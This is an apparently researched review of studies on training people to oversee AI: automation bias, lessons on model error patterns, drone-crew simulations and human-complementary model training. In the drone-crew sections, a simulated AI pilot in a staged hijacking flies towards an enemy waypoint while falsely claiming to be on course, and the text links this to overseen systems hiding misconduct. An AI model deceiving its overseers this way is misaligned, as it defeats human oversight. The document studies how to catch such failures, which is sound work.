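Bahner and colleagues then tried the reverse and trained people with an aid that missed faults. They report results for 23 engineering students, who supervised a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. The system ran automatically until something broke. The aid would then raise an alarm, name the fault and suggest a repair. Students could check its diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs. Each reading disappeared after ten seconds, so the log of clicks showed what each student had looked at.

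The students practised finding faults by hand before using the aid. The researchers warned all of them that it could fail and told them to cross-check. For about half of the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults in training. In the 100-minute test, it handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% failed to notice that fault before it became severe, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training. The groups were small, and these percentages correspond to about eight of ten students and two of eleven.

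When the aid missed another fault later in the test, the gap between the groups had almost closed (22% against 18%). The warned students had apparently learned about as much from a single failure during the test as the others had learned from training. But most of them had overlooked that failure, which did no harm in a simulator but may harm patients in a hospital.

The aid misdiagnosed the last fault, and 74% of the students followed its advice. Students who had learned that the aid could miss a fault were no less likely to follow it than the others. In both experiments, training protected people only against the kind of failure they had already experienced. Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of every function the automation performs. An AI assistant that flags suspicious outputs and explains its verdicts has at least two such functions, so its overseers would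 need to practise on faults it fails to flag and on wrong explanations.

A larger experiment in 2010 suggests that seeing an aid fail once can be enough to make people less likely to follow its later mistakes. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had 88 engineering students use a similar simulator. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis was false. It then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses in a row before a false one. Two of the 44 students who had already seen a false diagnosis followed this later one (4.5%), compared with nine of the 44 who had not (20.4%). The number of correct diagnoses beforehand made no significant difference, but the longest session lasted only two hours. Overseers who work with a reliable AI for months may need reminders, such as the fake threats that airports plant in live baggage screening.

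Of the 11 students who followed the final false diagnosis, five had looked at all the information they needed to reject it. Four of those five seemed not to have taken it in. An organisation that logs whether overseers open the evidence would count these students as careful.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier studies, concludes that automation bias affects novices and experts alike and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The Berlin experiments are compatible with this if "prevented" means eliminated, since some trained students still followed bad advice. A drop from 20% to 5% would still be useful.

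These experiments are also relevant to AI-literacy training, which teaches people in general terms how AI systems work and go wrong. Every student received the warning, a very short version of such training, so the experiments can't show how much the warning helped. They do show that people who have been told about a failure can still gain a lot from experiencing one.

### Choosing examples to teach from

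The aid in Berlin could fail in two main ways, both of which an instructor could demonstrate in an afternoon. But a language model may be unreliable on dozens of topics, so somebody has to choose which failures to show. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) presents an algorithm to make this choice.

In the algorithm's simple model of the learner, a person who has studied an example applies its lesson to any new case that is similar enough and falls back on old habits everywhere else. If several examples are similar enough, the person follows a weighted vote of their lessons, in which closer examples count for more. The algorithm starts with no examples and repeatedly adds the one that would remove the most errors from the team's decisions. For each example, it also sets how similar a new case must be for the lesson to apply.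 In the version used for teaching, all the cases a lesson covers must call for the same decision, either to trust the AI or to ignore it.

If learners behave as the model assumes, this procedure achieves at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the error reduction that the best possible set of examples would achieve. For example, if an untaught person makes 30 errors and the best set would cut this to 10, the procedure's set would cut it to about 17 or fewer. Finding the best set is too slow when there are many examples to choose from.

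In the experiment, crowdworkers answered questions about passages from Wikipedia. They could type an answer or press a button to let the AI answer, without seeing what it would say. Each of nine teaching examples had four stages:

1. The worker answered the question or left it to the AI.
2. The worker saw the correct answer, the AI's answer and whether the AI had been the better choice.
3. The worker saw two contrasting examples, which marked roughly where the lesson stopped applying, and a list of typical words.
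4. The worker wrote a rule in their own words, which stayed on screen during the test.

The AI was simulated to be always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others, so a correct rule would be something like "the AI is bad at soccer". Mozannar and colleagues had first examined one of the best real models for the task and found it error-prone in only a few small areas. They therefore tested their method on an AI that was far easier to learn about than the real one.

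Even so, only 25 of the 50 workers they taught wrote accurate rules. Others wrote rules that were too broad, such as "AI is good at people" when the AI was good at musicians. Workers with accurate rules averaged 62.8 out of 100 on a score of how closely the words of an answer matched the correct one, and the rest averaged 53.5. The rules may have caused this difference, but workers who write accurate rules may also be more careful readers.

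Overall, taught workers scored 58.2, and an untaught group scored 57.6. The comparison slightly favours the untaught group because they could see the AI's answers during the test. Taught workers did better on the questions they chose to answer themselves (67.6 against 57.6), but worse on those they left to the AI (50.7 against 57.8). They had become better at recognising when to rely on themselves, but they still left the AI many questions on topics it always got wrong.

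### Having a language model write the rules

Half of the workers could not work out the rules from examples, so the next step was to give people the rules. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, automated this step. They first recorded how people performed alone and when they relied on the AI before being trained. An algorithm then searched for groups of similar cases in which changing whether people relied on the AI would correct the most answers.

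A language model described each group after seeing some cases from inside it and some from outside. To improve the description, the software looked for an outside case that matched the description and an inside case that didn't, then asked the language model to try again. One group contained pictures of empty highways at night. The first description didn't say the highways were empty, because the captions mentioned cars only when there were some. After seeing a busy street at night as a counterexample, the language model added that the highway was clear.

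People then took one lesson for each group of cases. In each lesson, they judged a case, found out whether they and the AI were right, and read the group's description along with advice to use or ignore the AI. They also saw how accurate people and the AI were on such cases. At the end, they repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

Mozannar and colleagues tested these lessons on two tasks. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs with help from an image-recognition model. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI language model, which also gave a one-sentence explanation. Some people saw the advice on screen during the test, and only some of them had taken the lessons.

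| Accuracy | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI, after lessons, with advice on screen | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| People with AI, advice on screen only | 81.4% | 69.8% |

Lessons raised accuracy on the traffic lights by a statistically significant 5.4 percentage points. The taught team's average also met the standard for complementarity, although the significance test compared it only with the untaught team. A simpler course, which gave feedback on examples chosen by another method, reached 80.4%, which was not significantly better than no lessons. Mozannar and colleagues therefore suggest that their lessons did more than make people familiar with the task. But the two courses were only 2.2 points apart, a difference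 that could be due to chance.

The lessons made no difference on the exam questions. Showing advice on screen without lessons may have done harm, since accuracy was about five points lower and people took six seconds longer per question, but the drop in accuracy was not significant after correction for the number of tests. Mozannar and colleagues attribute the null result partly to the large gap between people and the AI. They also note that GPT-3.5-turbo's explanations often included expressions of doubt, which people may have used to judge when to be careful without any lessons. If so, lessons might be more useful with a model whose wrong answers sound fluent and confident.

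### Which failure patterns are worth teaching

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, tried to find out where the method had failed on exam questions. They divided it into four stages:

1. Collect a model's answers to a set of questions and separate the right ones from the wrong ones.
2. Use software to describe what many of the wrong ones have in common.
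3. Turn these failure patterns into guidelines, such as "do not use the AI for equations with one unknown", and teach them to people.
4. Measure whether the teaching worked.

Teaching is pointless if the errors have nothing in common, so they defined two measures of whether a pattern is worth teaching:

coverage = wrong answers that fit the pattern / all wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers that fit the pattern / right answers that fit the pattern

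Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. A pattern fits 60 of the answers, and 24 of those are wrong. The pattern's coverage, the share of all errors that fit it, is 24/100, or 24%. Its error ratio, the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones, is 24/36, or 0.67, whereas its error rate is 24/60, or 40%. An overseer who knows the pattern can encounter 24% of the errors by examining 6% of the answers. About 8% of the remaining 940 answers are wrong.

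A pattern needs a reasonably high error ratio and reasonably high coverage. "Complex problems" might cover most of a model's errors, but it would also fit so many right answers that the overseer would learn little from it. A pattern with an error ratio of 20 and a coverage of 1% would be reliable but would rarely apply. Stringham and colleagues required an error ratio of at least 0.5, meaning at least one wrong answer in every three. They note that a lower threshold may be appropriate in medicine, or for a model that rarely errs.

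They looked for such patterns in 4,900 school mathematics problems, each labelled with the skill it required. For GPT-3.5-turbo, five skills met the threshold and covered 37.6% of its errors. For GPT-4o, a later and stronger OpenAI model, only one skill met it, covering 11.2% of errors. They also excluded a skill with 0% accuracy to avoid skewing the analysis, although such a reliable pattern would be the easiest to teach.

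A GPT-4o user would have less to memorise, but would get no warning of almost nine in ten errors. Better models may not always have fewer error patterns, since three Claude models had between four and seven on the same problems. All of these models are now several generations old. The analysis could also miss patterns that its labels don't cover, because errors that look scattered across school skills might have something else in common, such as long sentences or large numbers.

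Stringham and colleagues next tested whether software could find the patterns without seeing the labels. They had another model rate how well each generated description matched a known pattern, on a scale from 1 to 5. The method from the 2023 study never averaged above 3.25. A score of 3 usually meant the description left out something important. For abstract algebra, for example, the method described complex mathematical problem-solving in general. Showing GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common worked better on most of the tests, with averages between 2.9 and 4.5. The people in the 2023 study may therefore have learned little about exam questions because their rules were vague.

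### What the lessons changed

Stringham and colleagues then repeated the exam-question experiment with a different outcome. They reused the questions and rules from the 2023 study, but participants no longer had to answer the questions. They only had to say whether they would use the AI for each one, would not use it, or were uncertain.

The researchers planned to recruit crowdworkers, but in a pilot with six of them, some gave nonsensical reasons for their choices and others misunderstood the task. Rewriting the instructions did not help enough, so the researchers instead recruited 20 people through their own network, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends. Each participant judged 20 questions, took the lessons and judged the same 20 again. Eighteen improved, and the average improvement was large and statistically significant. People without graduate training in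 computer science gained 20 percentage points, compared with 11 for those with it, so such lessons may be most useful to overseers who know little about AI.

The gain is hard to interpret for two reasons. The study had no untaught group, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the questions twice. Raters in the DeepMind fact-checking study also improved with practice alone. The test also included five questions that fitted none of the rules, for which the expected response seems to have been "uncertain". Participants could hardly have known this before the lessons. They got none of these questions right beforehand and 63% afterwards. If these questions made up a quarter of the test, they would have added about 16 points to the average, which could be most of the gain.

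The results by subject are more informative. The table shows how often participants correctly predicted whether the AI would succeed, for the subjects where their accuracy changed most and every subject where it fell.

| Subject | Before lessons | After lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Anatomy | 50% | 40% |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
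| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

The lessons had mentioned all but one of the subjects in which people improved, and none of the four in which they got worse. Stringham and colleagues think that participants extended the rules to these four subjects. One rule was that the AI did well on sociology, and people seem to have applied it to questions about moral scenarios. They expected the AI to fail on 16 of those questions before the lessons and on only three afterwards. Another rule was that the AI did badly on calculations, and people seem to have applied it to statistics and machine learning, where the AI was often right.

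The mistake about moral scenarios is the more dangerous one, because an overseer who trusts an AI unnecessarily lets errors through, which is worse than wasting time on unneeded checks. An instructor could reduce this danger by teaching mainly the AI's weaknesses, or by requiring more evidence before teaching a strength. It would also help overseers to practise on cases just outside each rule, which the contrasting examples in the 2021 study were meant to provide.

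### Knowing that the AI is wrong without knowing the answer

Predicting an AI's failures is a different skill from correcting them. A person may know that a model is bad at abstract algebra but be even worse at it themselves. Stringham and colleagues argue that team accuracy doesn't show what such a person has learned, because they may still use the AI's answer for lack of a better one.

That may be the right decision. In the example above, the AI is right on 36 of the 60 answers that fit the failure pattern. If people are right 52.8% of the time, as they were on the exam questions, ignoring the AI and answering all 60 themselves would give about 32 right answers. They would lose four by following the lesson. If they are right 78.5% of the time, as with the traffic lights, they would get about 47. In general, when people are right on a share h of the cases in a pattern, ignoring the AI improves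 accuracy only if

error ratio > (1 − h) / h

The threshold is 0.89 for the exam-takers and 0.27 for the people looking for traffic lights. This may be another reason lessons helped with one task and not the other, though people's accuracy within a pattern can differ from their average. The 2023 method partly allowed for this by comparing people with the AI when it chose what to teach, whereas choosing patterns by error ratio alone does not.

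The outcome to measure depends on what the overseer can do after spotting a likely failure. If they can stop the output and send it to a specialist, predicting failures is most of their job, so the organisation should measure how well they do it. If they have to supply the answer themselves, the organisation should measure the accuracy of the final answers, and its overseers may need lessons in the subject itself, such as algebra, more than lessons about the AI.

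### Untaught failures and new models

An overseer will meet failures that no lesson covered. In the 2021 study, Mozannar and colleagues compared taught and untaught workers on topics that the teaching examples had not covered. Taught workers scored 70.9 and untaught workers 72.9, with margins of error of more than ten points. These scores give no sign that the lessons carried over to new topics, but the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

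Overseers who learn one pattern may also relax about everything else. Suppose an overseer catches 30 of the 100 errors in the 1,000 answers. After learning the pattern, they catch 80% of the 24 errors that fit it and still catch 30% of the other 76, for a total of 42. But if they now skim the answers outside the pattern and catch only 10% of the errors there, the total falls to about 27, which is fewer than they caught before the lesson. The spacecraft experiment is mildly reassuring, because students who had learned to watch for missed alarms still checked the aid's diagnoses about as often as the other students did.

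None of these experiments replaced the AI between the lessons and the test, but the mathematics results give some idea of what would happen. Someone who had learned GPT-3.5-turbo's five failure patterns and then switched to GPT-4o would be wary of at least four skills on which the new model no longer met the failure threshold. They might also not know about the one skill on which it did. Players of the Marvin game had the same problem when an update introduced new kinds of error.

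Experience of missed alarms and false diagnoses might stay useful longer than knowledge of an assistant's weak topics, because any assistant that raises alarms can miss one, whatever the topic. A test would need two groups, one that had met both kinds of failure in an old version and one that had only been warned about them. Both would then work with a new version whose errors fell on different topics.

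## Simulator studies of crews that rehearse with an AI member

The lessons described so far were for people who worked alone. Crews usually train together, and they spend much of that time practising how to work with one another, including learning who needs which information and when. An oversight team that rehearsed this way might improve even without knowing in advance how the system it oversees will fail.

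### Three ways to train a team

The National Academies committee describes the three methods that appear most often in research on human teams: procedural training, cross-training and perturbation training. No single method suits every team, and the committee leaves open whether any of them would work for teams that include an AI.

In *procedural training*, a team repeats a standard sequence of actions, with positive reinforcement. Organisations often use it where workload is high and departing from the procedure could have serious consequences. An oversight team could drill a sequence in which the overseer judges an output, opens the evidence, reads the assistant's verdict and then passes or stops the output. The instructor doesn't need to know how the overseen system tends to fail, but the drill gives no practice in situations the sequence doesn't fit.

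In *cross-training*, each member learns the others' duties. The committee reports that this generally makes human teams more effective, especially by improving their shared understanding of the work. An overseer could spend a day doing the assistant's job, splitting reports into claims and searching for evidence on each one. They would learn which claims are hard to check, but less about how the assistant goes wrong, because a person doing the job makes different mistakes from a language model. Researchers have also written algorithms that let a robot learn from swapping roles with a human.

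In *perturbation training*, an instructor might cut the link between two team members, who then have to pass messages through a third. In some direct comparisons, perturbation training worked better than cross-training. For an oversight team, the instructor could switch off the assistant's web search halfway through a session.

Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies for handling unknown faults, and perturbation training comes closest to this. But a team has to notice a fault before it can adapt, and a fluent false statement is harder to notice than a broken link because it doesn't interrupt anything.

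### How well team training works for people

*Does Team Training Improve Team Performance?* (2008), a meta-analysis of research on human teams, concludes that training improves what members know, how they feel about the team, how they work together and how well they perform. The benefit depended partly on the content of the training, the size of the team and the stability of its membership. Stability could matter for an oversight team, since every update to its AI member in effect replaces that member.

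People also improve at a task just by repeating it, as the fact-checkers in the DeepMind study did, so a fair test needs a comparison group. Mcewan, Ruissen and colleagues pooled only controlled studies in *The effectiveness of teamwork training on teamwork behaviors and team performance*, which covered 72 training programmes and 8,439 participants. They also found positive effects.

*Crew resource management training effectiveness* (2008) is a meta-analysis of crew resource management, the cockpit training that airlines developed. Participants liked the training, rating it about 4 out of 5. It had large effects on their attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on their knowledge. By convention, a large effect is at least 0.8 standard deviations and a medium one is about 0.5. At those thresholds, the average trained person would score higher than about 79% of untrained people on attitudes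 and behaviour, and about 69% on knowledge. The meta-analysis also recommends that researchers report their data more rigorously so that others can calculate effect sizes.

None of the four outcomes is an accident rate. Accidents are so rare that it would be hard to confirm even a very successful programme by counting them. Suppose untrained crews crash once in a million flights and training halves that rate. A study would need roughly 50 million flights by trained crews, and as many by untrained ones, to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Aircraft and air traffic control would also improve in the meantime. The case that crew resource management prevents accidents therefore relies on a reasonable inference from changes in how crews behave.

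An organisation can test an oversight team more directly, without waiting for an accident, by planting a hundred known errors among the outputs and comparing the number that trained and untrained overseers stop. The result will be misleading if the planted errors are easier to notice than natural ones.

### A drone crew with a human playing the AI

*The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) studied 30 crews in a simulated drone ground station. Each crew had a navigator, a photographer and a pilot, who communicated by text chat. The navigators and photographers were 60 people recruited from Arizona State University and the surrounding area, with an average age of 22.5. The researchers told them that the pilot was a "synthetic teammate", a computer program with limited language skills. The pilot was actually a member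 of the research team, who followed a script in another room. This setup, known as the Wizard of Oz method, let the researchers make the agent fail on cue.

The crew had to photograph targets on the ground. For each target, the navigator told the pilot about the route and its limits on speed and altitude. The pilot and photographer then agreed on a speed and altitude that suited the camera settings, and the photographer reported whether the picture was good. The faster a crew exchanged this information, the sooner it could move on to the next target.

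The agent was a peer in this crew. The navigator and photographer depended on it and had to notice its mistakes, but judging its work was not their main task, so they had less time to watch it than a dedicated overseer would.

To design the training, the researchers compared the three most effective and three least effective crews from an earlier experiment. They concluded that crews needed to share information promptly to cope with equipment failures, and to keep communicating with the agent to cope with the agent's failures. They designed one kind of training for each problem and gave each kind to ten crews. The other ten crews served as controls. Every crew had 30 minutes of slides and a 40-minute practice mission.

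| Training | Slides | Practice mission |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Controls, roles and the basic procedure | The agent waited 60 seconds before sending or requesting essential information |
| Timely exchange | Also explained what information each member had and encouraged sharing | The agent waited only 20 seconds |
| Warning | Also said that the agent was still in development, made mistakes and required persistence | The agent replied late, and a researcher told the crew to resend the message because it might be malfunctioning |

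The crews then flew five missions of 40 minutes each. The first went normally, and each of the others included two failures. Four of the eight were equipment failures. The photographer lost flight data, the pilot lost flight data, the photographer could no longer send messages to the pilot, and all the screens shut down one after another. Three were failures of the agent:

- It kept asking for information that the crew had already sent.
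- It used the wrong speed and altitude for a target.
- In a simulated hijacking, it flew towards an enemy waypoint while claiming to be on course.

The remaining failure combined both kinds, and the researchers left it out of the analysis. Crews had 5.5 to 10 minutes to overcome each failure.

### What the training changed

Johnson and colleagues measured communication by counting messages that volunteered information, such as status updates and suggestions, and messages that asked for it:

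anticipation ratio = messages volunteering information / messages requesting information

They also gave crews a speed score for each target. It started at 1,000 and dropped by one point for every second the drone spent near the target and by 200 points for a missed photograph. The table shows the main results. The p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the training had no effect.

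| Outcome | Result | Overall test |
|---|---|---|
| Agent failures overcome | Timely-exchange crews did better than controls (p = .024) | χ²(2) = 6.66, p = .036 |
| Equipment failures overcome | No significant difference | χ²(2) = 0.32, p = .853 |
| Speed score | Timely-exchange crews did better than controls (p = .007), but not significantly better than warned crews (p = .160) | F(2, 934) = 3.20, p = .041 |
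| Anticipation ratio | Timely-exchange crews had a higher ratio than controls (p = .030) and warned crews (p = .006) | F(2, 30) = 4.73, p = .016 |
| Agreement with "I trusted the pilot" | Warned crews' trust held steady, and ended higher than that of controls (p = .002) and timely-exchange crews (p = .049) | F(2, 25) = 6.67, p = .005, for change over time |
| Longer questionnaire about trust in the agent | No significant difference | F(2, 25) = 1.64, p = .214, for change over time |

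The improvement on agent failures was a surprise. Johnson and colleagues had expected timely exchange to help when equipment failed and the warning to help when the agent failed, but neither prediction was correct. With ten crews and three agent failures, each kind of training had at most 30 chances to show an effect, so a few different outcomes could have changed the result. An unexpected finding from such a small sample needs to be replicated before an organisation relies on it.

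The researchers offer a plausible explanation. To get past a misunderstanding, the crew had to keep sending the agent correct information, and the timely-exchange crews were used to sending information early. Equipment failures required skills the training had not covered, such as passing a message through a different teammate or getting data from someone who did not normally supply it. Perturbation training would give crews practice at this, and Johnson and colleagues recommend studying it combined with their own methods.

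The speed result is weaker than it looks. The paper reports an effect size of .07, but the test statistics imply about .007. An effect of that size means the training explained less than 1% of the variation left after accounting for differences between targets and missions. The test also seems to treat each crew's many photographs as separate observations, which can make a difference among 30 crews look more certain than it is.

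Which agent failures the crews overcame matters for oversight. When the agent misunderstood a message, the crew succeeded by helping it. Only the hijacking required them to disbelieve the agent and report it to somebody else. Because the main test combines all three agent failures, the timely-exchange crews may have become better at helping a confused agent but not at catching a deceptive one.

### Steadier trust without better performance

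The warned crews still trusted the agent after it failed several times. Johnson and colleagues interpret this as a benefit, because crews that expect failures are less likely to give up on an agent when it fails. But steady trust is appropriate only if it matches the agent's reliability, and the study did not compare the two. An overseer whose trust stays the same after repeated failures may have had accurate expectations from the start or may be ignoring the evidence. The same pattern did not appear in the longer questionnaire, which asked about the agent's ability, integrity and benevolence.

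The warning did not help crews overcome more failures. One reason may be that only the agent, as pilot, could steer the drone, so a crew that distrusted it still had to use it or give up on the target. An overseer who can stop an output and send it to a specialist has more options and might gain more from a warning.

The warned crews also had little relevant practice. They had seen the agent reply late, but during the missions it misunderstood messages, used the wrong settings and lied about its destination. In the spacecraft experiments by Bahner and colleagues, experience of one kind of failure did not protect people against another. The drone results fit that pattern, though the researchers did not test this explanation.

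### Habits that spread from an agent to its crew

Johnson and colleagues attribute the effect of timely exchange to *entrainment*, in which team members come to match each other in when and what they communicate. In the practice mission, the agent supplied information early and soon asked for anything missing. It then returned to its slower routine, but these crews kept volunteering more information than the other crews for the rest of the day. The study did not test whether the habit lasted for weeks.

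Entrainment can also do harm. In an earlier experiment with this simulator, a computer program acted as the pilot. McNeese, Demir and colleagues report in *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* that crews with the program performed as well as all-human crews but communicated and coordinated less effectively. According to Johnson and colleagues, the program's limited communication seems to have led the people to share less information too. Crews with an expert human pilot became better at sharing information.

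An AI assistant that waits for questions might similarly teach overseers to stop volunteering what they know. For example, an overseer who has heard from a customer about a billing error might not mention it to an assistant that never asks for outside information. An assistant that offers information early could encourage a better exchange, as long as it offers evidence rather than the verdicts or suggested answers that misled people in the judging experiments.

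### Equipment failures and agent failures

*An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams* (Demir, McNeese and colleagues, 2019) used the same simulator to compare how crews cope when equipment fails and when the agent fails. Each of 22 crews completed ten missions over two sessions, held one or two weeks apart, and a researcher again played the pilot. The study used the times of the crews' messages to measure how long each crew took to work out a new approach and put it into practice. By this measure, crews were more resilient when equipment failed than when the agent did, and they also made better progress towards their targets.

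Demir and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. Equipment failures were more explicit because at least one member communicated with the others about them. The agent's abnormal behaviour was less straightforward, so people took longer to identify it as a failure. People may also have trusted the agent too much and themselves too little, so they let the failure continue.

McNeese and colleagues, who appear to describe the same experiment, report that crews overcame 65% of equipment failures and 64% of agent failures. Crews therefore seem to have been slower with agent failures but about equally likely to succeed. However, the researchers set time limits according to the difficulty of each failure, so similar success rates don't mean that the two kinds were equally hard to deal with.

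The crews did much worse when attackers supposedly hijacked the agent, which Demir and colleagues treated as a separate category. The agent flew the drone towards enemy territory and denied that it was going there. Only nine of the 22 crews (41%) dealt with this successfully, even though they had flight information that contradicted the agent. During training, the experimenters had also pointed out the forbidden waypoint to the navigators and told them to raise the alarm if the drone headed for it.

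The hijacking is the failure in these experiments most similar to an overseen system hiding its own misconduct. It happened only once per crew, in the last ten minutes of the last mission, so tiredness may explain part of the poor result. A drill could still make such a failure easier to catch. For example, the navigator could compare the drone's heading with the agent's stated destination after every waypoint, even when nothing seemed wrong. An overseer of a coding agent could similarly compare the agent's summary with the list of files it had changed.

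Too much trust does not fully explain why crews missed agent failures. Average trust in the agent fell from 4.09 to 3.54 on a five-point scale between the two sessions. People also said they wanted to monitor the agent (4.18) more than their human teammate (3.30). Some may have distrusted the agent but been too busy with their own tasks to check it, in which case lowering their trust further would not have given them more time.

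The least successful crews reported less trust in the agent on one question, but poor performance may have caused the distrust. In the experiment by Johnson and colleagues, steadier trust did not improve performance. An instructor should therefore measure whether people catch failures rather than rely on how much they say they trust the AI.

### Gaps in the research on training

In 2022, the National Academies committee listed ten gaps in the research on training human-AI teams. The drone study by Johnson and colleagues partly addresses two of them. One is how training affects people's trust in AI teammates, and the warned crews provide some evidence on this. The other is the use of AI teammates as trainers. The faster agent acted as a trainer by setting an example, although a person was playing the agent.

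Advances in AI have reduced another gap, the difficulty of training with agents that can't use ordinary language well. The 22 crews in the earlier experiment had to write to the AI pilot using templates of permitted phrases, which current language models don't need. But a language model that misunderstands a request may give a fluent, confident answer, whereas the AI pilot repeated its question. A crew might therefore miss a misunderstanding that the drone crews could see.

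Several gaps concern how much a team has to learn. People need to understand their own roles and the AI teammate, and know how to work with both the AI and other people. The committee worried that training in all this could overwhelm them. It called for training at several levels, including practice between AI agents, and for simulators in which whole teams can train. Another problem was how to teach teamwork to AI systems that do not understand its basic concepts.

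The committee also called for practice with both accurate and inaccurate AI, so that teams can keep working when an AI system fails. An oversight team has two AI systems that can be wrong, which gives it four situations to practise:

| Overseen system | Assistant | What the overseer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Raises no alarm | Pass the output |
| Right | Raises a false alarm | Check the alarm and dismiss it |
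| Wrong | Raises an alarm | Confirm the error and stop the output |
| Wrong | Raises no alarm | Find the error without the assistant's help |

Errors that the assistant misses are the hardest to include in rehearsals. If an instructor prepares 20 faulty outputs and the assistant catches 90% of faults, the overseer will see only about two faults without an alarm. To provide ten, the instructor would need about 100 faulty outputs. Switching off the alarm for some faults would be quicker, but most of those would be faults that the assistant normally catches. If these are also easier for people to notice, the overseer will be poorly prepared for the faults that the assistant misses.

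An instructor also has to decide how often the AI should fail during practice. If it is wrong in a quarter of practice cases but in only one of 50 at work, overseers may learn to distrust it too much. If it fails at a realistic rate, they may see no failures during the session. An instructor could use a high rate to teach overseers what failures look like, tell them the rate is artificial, and then use a realistic rate to test whether they stay alert.

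The committee said that organisations would have to reassess their training constantly because AI systems keep changing. Some parts may need less revision than others. The timely-exchange course in the drone study took 70 minutes and taught a habit that did not depend on a list of the agent's weaknesses. The habit persisted after a small change in the agent, which became slower after training. A new model version may differ in much more than pace, and the study did not test that. Still, an organisation would probably have to rewrite a list of weak topics more often than a lesson on sharing information.

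The committee left open when teams should practise a standard procedure and when they should practise varied situations. An oversight team could drill the steps for stopping an output, since hesitation or confusion at that point could let a known error through. It could use more varied sessions to practise noticing errors and working around missing information. Drills alone may not be enough, since the timely-exchange crews' habit of sharing gave them no clear advantage when equipment failed.

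## Studies that train the AI to fit its human partner

The crews in the drone studies had to adapt to an agent that followed a script. A developer can also adapt the AI to the people it works with, for example by training it to improve the team's results instead of its own.

### Training for the team's score

Developers usually make a model as accurate as they can and only then add a rule for deferring to people. Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, trained the model and the rule together, using records of how people had answered the same cases. For each case x, the system produces its own prediction m(x) and a weight q(x), between 0 and 1, for the human's answer h. In one version of the method, training minimises

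loss(right answer, q(x) × h + (1 − q(x)) × m(x)) + c × q(x)

where c is the cost of asking a person. When q(x) is close to 1, the combined answer is almost entirely the human's, so an error in m(x) hardly matters and the model can concentrate on other cases.

Wilder and colleagues tried this on two tasks. One was sorting galaxy images into five classes, with a single volunteer as the human and the consensus of more than 30 volunteers as the right answer. The other was detecting the spread of breast cancer in 127 slides of lymph-node tissue, which a panel of pathologists had judged under time pressure. They compared joint training with training the parts separately, scoring each by its errors plus a penalty for consulting people. In one family of models, joint training reduced this total for galaxies by an average of 39% with the simplest model and about 9% with larger ones. For the cancer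 slides, the average reductions were about 5% and less than 2%. At some penalty levels, joint training did slightly worse.

More than 68% of the pathologists' errors on the cancer slides were on just 10% of the slides. The separately trained model got 29% of that group wrong. The jointly trained model got none of them wrong, but it made more errors on slides that pathologists almost always judged correctly. According to the theory, this kind of specialisation is desirable, but the group contained only about 13 of the 127 slides, so the improvement amounts to about four slides.

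Small models gained most because they cannot learn the whole task, so it matters more which parts they learn well. Current language models have far more capacity, so an assistant built on one might gain little from this training unless the task is still hard for it. The gains also grew when a missed cancer counted twice as much as a false alarm. This is encouraging for oversight, where missing a fault is often the worse mistake. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) extends the approach to choosing a course of action and to teams of several people with different abilities.

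A model trained this way fits the people whose answers it learned from, so it may suit the team less well once they improve or leave, as with a router fitted to novices. An overseer who has the final say may also reject the model's advice, because a model that is right where people are wrong will often contradict them when they feel sure. The title of *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) sums up this dilemma.

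### A less accurate model in a better team

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, studied a team in which the person has the final say. The person either accepts the AI's recommendation or ignores it and solves the case alone. A right decision earns 1 point, a mistake costs β points, and solving a case costs λ points of effort. If people who solve cases are right with probability a, they should accept a recommendation when the AI's confidence is at least

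a − λ / (1 + β)

For a person who is always right, with λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the threshold is 75%. Suppose this person can work with either of two models on 100 cases:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confident cases, which the person accepts | 50, all right | 70, of which 68 right |
| Unsure cases, which the person solves | 50, of which 35 right | 30, of which 15 right |
| Model's own accuracy | 85% | 83% |
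| Team's score | 50 + 25 = 75 | 66 + 15 = 81 |

Model A is more accurate, but it gives many of its right answers on cases where the person ignores it. Model B makes the better team because it saves the person 20 cases of work, although that team makes two mistakes and the team with Model A makes none. If the penalty for a mistake were more than 4 points, Model A would make the better team. An overseer whose job is to prevent serious harm may therefore still want the most accurate model available.

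A real Model B was difficult to build. Bansal and colleagues trained two types of model on two artificial datasets and four real ones, which covered credit, reoffending and deaths in hospital. Training for the team usually improved the team's expected score, which depends on how much confidence the model places in the right answer. But the score from the actual decisions fell on all four real datasets for both types of model. On one credit dataset, the simpler model had low confidence in every case, so the person had to solve them all. The team scored 0.500, compared with 0.575 with ordinary training of the same type of model.

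No people took part. A formula that always trusted the model's confidence stood in for the person. Bansal and colleagues warn that such a policy could be dangerous in real use. In the DeepMind fact-checking study, it would have accepted all of the model's confident errors.

### Swapping roles with a robot

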